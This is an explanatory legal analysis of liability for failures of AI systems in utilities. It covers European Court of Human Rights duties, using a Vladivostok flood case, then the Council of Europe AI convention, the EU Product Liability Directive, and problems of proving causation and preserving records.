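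The government had given five of the residents about €25 each and the sixth about €350. The court awarded €20,000 each to the three whose lives had been in danger and €10,000 each to two others, plus smaller sums for property losses they could document. The sixth resident received nothing because she had not claimed for distress and had no evidence of her losses. UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012) points out that the awards came nearly 11 years after the flood, and that similar victims in England could not be sure of compensation either.

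### The limits of the duty

A state breaches its duty to protect life only if it knew of the danger or was in a position to foresee it, and the court will not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden". Governments have limited money and many risks to deal with, so judges give them wide discretion in technical matters. A state that omits one measure can still meet its duty by taking another.

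Russia could not rely on these limits because the court was only asking officials to carry out their own decisions. A regulator would have a better defence if it had received no warning and its inspectors had to cover hundreds of waterworks.

### An AI system that no regulator assessed

Suppose a private utility's dosing controller responds incorrectly to a flood, the operator misses the alarm, and several customers die. The supplier had lawfully classified the controller as low-risk, so no regulator had assessed it.

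The families could argue that the lack of an assessment was itself a breach. If officials must assess all the risks of running a reservoir, they can hardly ignore software that determines how a city's drinking water is treated. The government might reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular error, but the court required Russian officials only to realise that they might one day have to release a lot of water, not to predict the storm. Similarly, a regulator can know that a plant may send out unsafe water without knowing how a model will fail.

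The government's stronger reply is that it can choose how to protect people. Inspectors would have done more for the utility's customers by making it install and test an independent shut-off valve than by studying the model. Requiring a separate assessment of every program in every plant might well be a disproportionate burden.

This reply should succeed if the state did take other measures, and the absence of an AI assessment would probably not be a violation. A regulator would be much harder to defend if it had never checked, by any method, what would happen if dosing went wrong, especially if someone had warned it about the single alarm. Only close relatives of those who died, or survivors whose own lives were in danger, can bring a claim under the right to life.

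Lawfully classifying an AI system as low-risk is a weak defence by itself. The houses below the Pionerskoye reservoir were lawful, even though the reservoir's operating instructions prohibited building there without flood protection. The authorities had never put that rule into planning law. The European Court of Human Rights counted the missing law as part of the state's failure, and it could treat a gap in AI law in the same way.

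Still, judges consider whether officials followed the law and how they reached their decisions. If lawmakers consulted engineers and left out dosing software because other rules already protected the water, a court would probably respect that choice. The state's defence is weaker if only the supplier considered how to classify the system, or if officials knew of the danger and excluded the system anyway. After a fatal blackout, a family's lawyer would quote the passage in the European Commission's draft guidelines that excludes the grid-imbalance forecaster despite the risk to supply. The case would be against a member state, because the EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

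It is less clear how far the three judgments apply to power cuts. The court called running a reservoir a dangerous industrial activity, which requires especially careful regulation, but it might not say the same of using a forecasting tool. A ventilator patient whose battery was running out would have a good argument that the blackout put their life at risk, unlike a neighbour who spent a mild evening in the dark.

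### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a new treaty, would make the duty to assess AI more explicit. It requires its parties to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, considering how severe and likely the harm is. They must do this repeatedly, keep records and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. HUDERIA is one way to carry out the assessment. These duties could cover a dosing controller or a grid forecaster, because they do not depend on whether the AI is a safety device or makes decisions about individuals.

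The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but it is weaker for other private companies. Each party must address the risks from those companies but can choose how. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act, adding only that other EU laws "may also apply". The convention would therefore add little protection where a private utility's controller falls outside the Act's high-risk category. The same source records that Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" but did not specify them.

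The convention was not yet in force in early December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May, and the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories a month later. On 1 September, the Dutch database still listed only the EU's ratification. Because the treaty has a waiting period of at least three months, four more ratifications after that date could not have brought it into force before January 2027. The convention also has no court of its own, so people would have to rely on national courts and authorities.

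### Claiming compensation

Most people harmed by an outage would first seek compensation in a national court. In the EU, the rules on defective products change on 9 December 2026, when the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), starts to apply. Under the directive, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but must prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

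The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software and electricity as products. Its recitals add that water and gas are products too, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Services as such do not count as products.

| What happened | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Contaminated tap water makes someone ill | Yes, because water is a product |
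| A voltage surge destroys a family's fridge | Yes, if the electricity was less safe than people can expect |
| A ventilator stops in a power cut and the patient dies | Only if a defective product, such as forecasting software, caused the power cut |
| Food spoils in a home freezer during the same power cut | The same condition applies |
| A shop loses a day's sales | No, because the directive excludes purely financial loss |

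Contaminated water is the simplest case because an affected family can sue the utility over the water without mentioning AI. The utility can then try to recover any damages it has to pay from the supplier of its control system.

A claim over a power cut is harder, because electricity that was never delivered can hardly be defective, so the family would have to show that the software was defective. The supplier might object that its tool only provided a forecast, and that information is not a product under the directive. This objection is fairly weak, because the directive treats AI software as a product and lists live traffic data for a navigation system as a possible component of a product. The objection would be stronger if the grid operator had only bought forecasts from a consultancy.

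The directive also helps claimants by requiring a supplier to pay full compensation even if someone else, such as an operator who missed an alarm, contributed to the harm. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, for example by running a generator indoors. A utility that develops a model for its own use counts as a manufacturer. But unless a country has removed the defence, suppliers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The supplier of a model that failed in an unprecedented flood would probably raise this defence.

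The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A controller installed earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product, but water it treats after that date would come under the new directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules. According to the recitals, an AI system's continued learning can do the same.

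#### When the utility was careless

A utility that buys its software is not normally the manufacturer, so a family harmed by a power cut would have to prove under national law that the utility was at fault. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the AI had caused the harm.

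Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced plans in February 2025 to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The withdrawal became official that October. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one parliamentary committee had considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. That view is easier to accept for harm from defective products, where the other directive provides similar help, than for harm from a utility's careless use of a sound product.

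Many countries also limit what a utility owes when supply fails, because one blackout could otherwise bankrupt it. German rules cap a network operator's liability for property damage caused by ordinary negligence at €5,000 per customer. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against Con Edison by a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout. The court held that the company owed the tenant no duty because its customer for the stair lighting was the landlord. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the state's grid operator has sovereign immunity, which blocks most claims for damages. The new EU Product Liability Directive overrides national caps, but only for claims about defective products.

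### Proving that the model caused the loss

In the reserve example, a forecast 700 MW too low and the loss of an 800 MW power station left 250,000 homes without power. A family suing the forecaster's supplier has to show that a sound forecast would have prevented their outage, which is difficult because sound forecasts are also sometimes wrong.

| Error of a sound forecast that day | Homes cut off anyway | Homes cut off because of the defect | Chance that the defect cut off a given home |
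|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 400 MW | 100,000 | 150,000 | 60% |
| 500 MW | 150,000 | 100,000 | 40% |

Suppose the court requires each family to prove that the defect more likely than not cut off its power, and nobody knows which homes would have kept power without the defect. If a sound forecast would still have been wrong by 400 MW, every family could win, including the 100,000 that would have lost power anyway. If it would have been wrong by 500 MW, every family could lose, even though the defect cut off 100,000 homes. The operator's load-shedding plan might resolve this by showing which districts the operator would have disconnected first.

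The family must also link the power cut to the death. During the 2003 New York blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122%, so the blackout caused about 55% of them (122 of every 222). Other deaths rose by 25%, so it caused only about 20% of those. On statistics alone, a family might just succeed if their relative died in a fall, but would fail if the cause was a heart attack. Evidence about the individual, such as a ventilator's record of when its battery ran out, can be much stronger.

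Two causal links may each seem more likely than not even though it is unlikely that both hold. If there is a 60% chance that the defect cut off a home's power and a 55% chance that the power cut killed the person living there, the chance of both is 33%, assuming the two are independent. Some courts would judge each link separately and rule for the family.

The new EU directive eases this burden. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume that point unless the defendant disproves it. The family would not have to explain how the model works. But a 20% or 33% chance is hard to call likely, so the presumption would not help everyone. Baird (2026) finds that member states are diverging on what counts as excessive difficulty, so similar families might get different results in different countries.

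### Records and inquiries that would change the result

A court must presume that a product was defective if the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product lacks logs that the law requires. But the AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and for those used in infrastructure only from December 2027. A supplier of a low-risk forecasting system would not break this requirement by keeping no logs. A system's classification therefore affects claimants' chance of compensation as well as the precautions required before a failure.

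Deployers must keep compulsory logs for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the logs may be deleted before a claim is brought. Injured people will not learn of the problem in the meantime through the right to an explanation, because the AI Act excludes infrastructure from it. A simple remedy would be to require operators to preserve all records once a serious outage occurs.

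The most useful records would let an expert reconstruct the day of the failure. They include the exact version of the model, the data it received, the forecast that staff saw, any competing forecasts and the reserve held as a result. The expert could then run a sound forecast on the same data and work out how much load the operator would still have shed. Reconstruction may be impossible without a saved copy of the model, because the supplier could have retrained it by the time anyone sues. The grid operator, not the supplier, will hold many of these records, and the directive leaves it to national law whether a court can demand them from a company that is not being sued.

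A public inquiry can collect the evidence more easily than a family can. The European Court of Human Rights requires an official criminal investigation when serious failings by the authorities over a dangerous activity have killed people or put their lives at risk, partly because often only the authorities know enough to establish the cause. In the Vladivostok case, the investigators' expert reports gave the civil courts enough evidence to rule on compensation. The residents lost in those courts, but the European Court found that they had had an effective remedy for their property claims, since a remedy does not have to guarantee success.

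Some families will be unable to prove their case even after a good inquiry. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody can be held liable, preferably without using public money. Such a scheme could pay claims based on a probability of causation that a court would reject. If the defect cut off 100,000 of the 250,000 homes and nobody could tell which, the scheme could pay every household 40% of its loss. Total payments would then roughly match the harm the defect caused.
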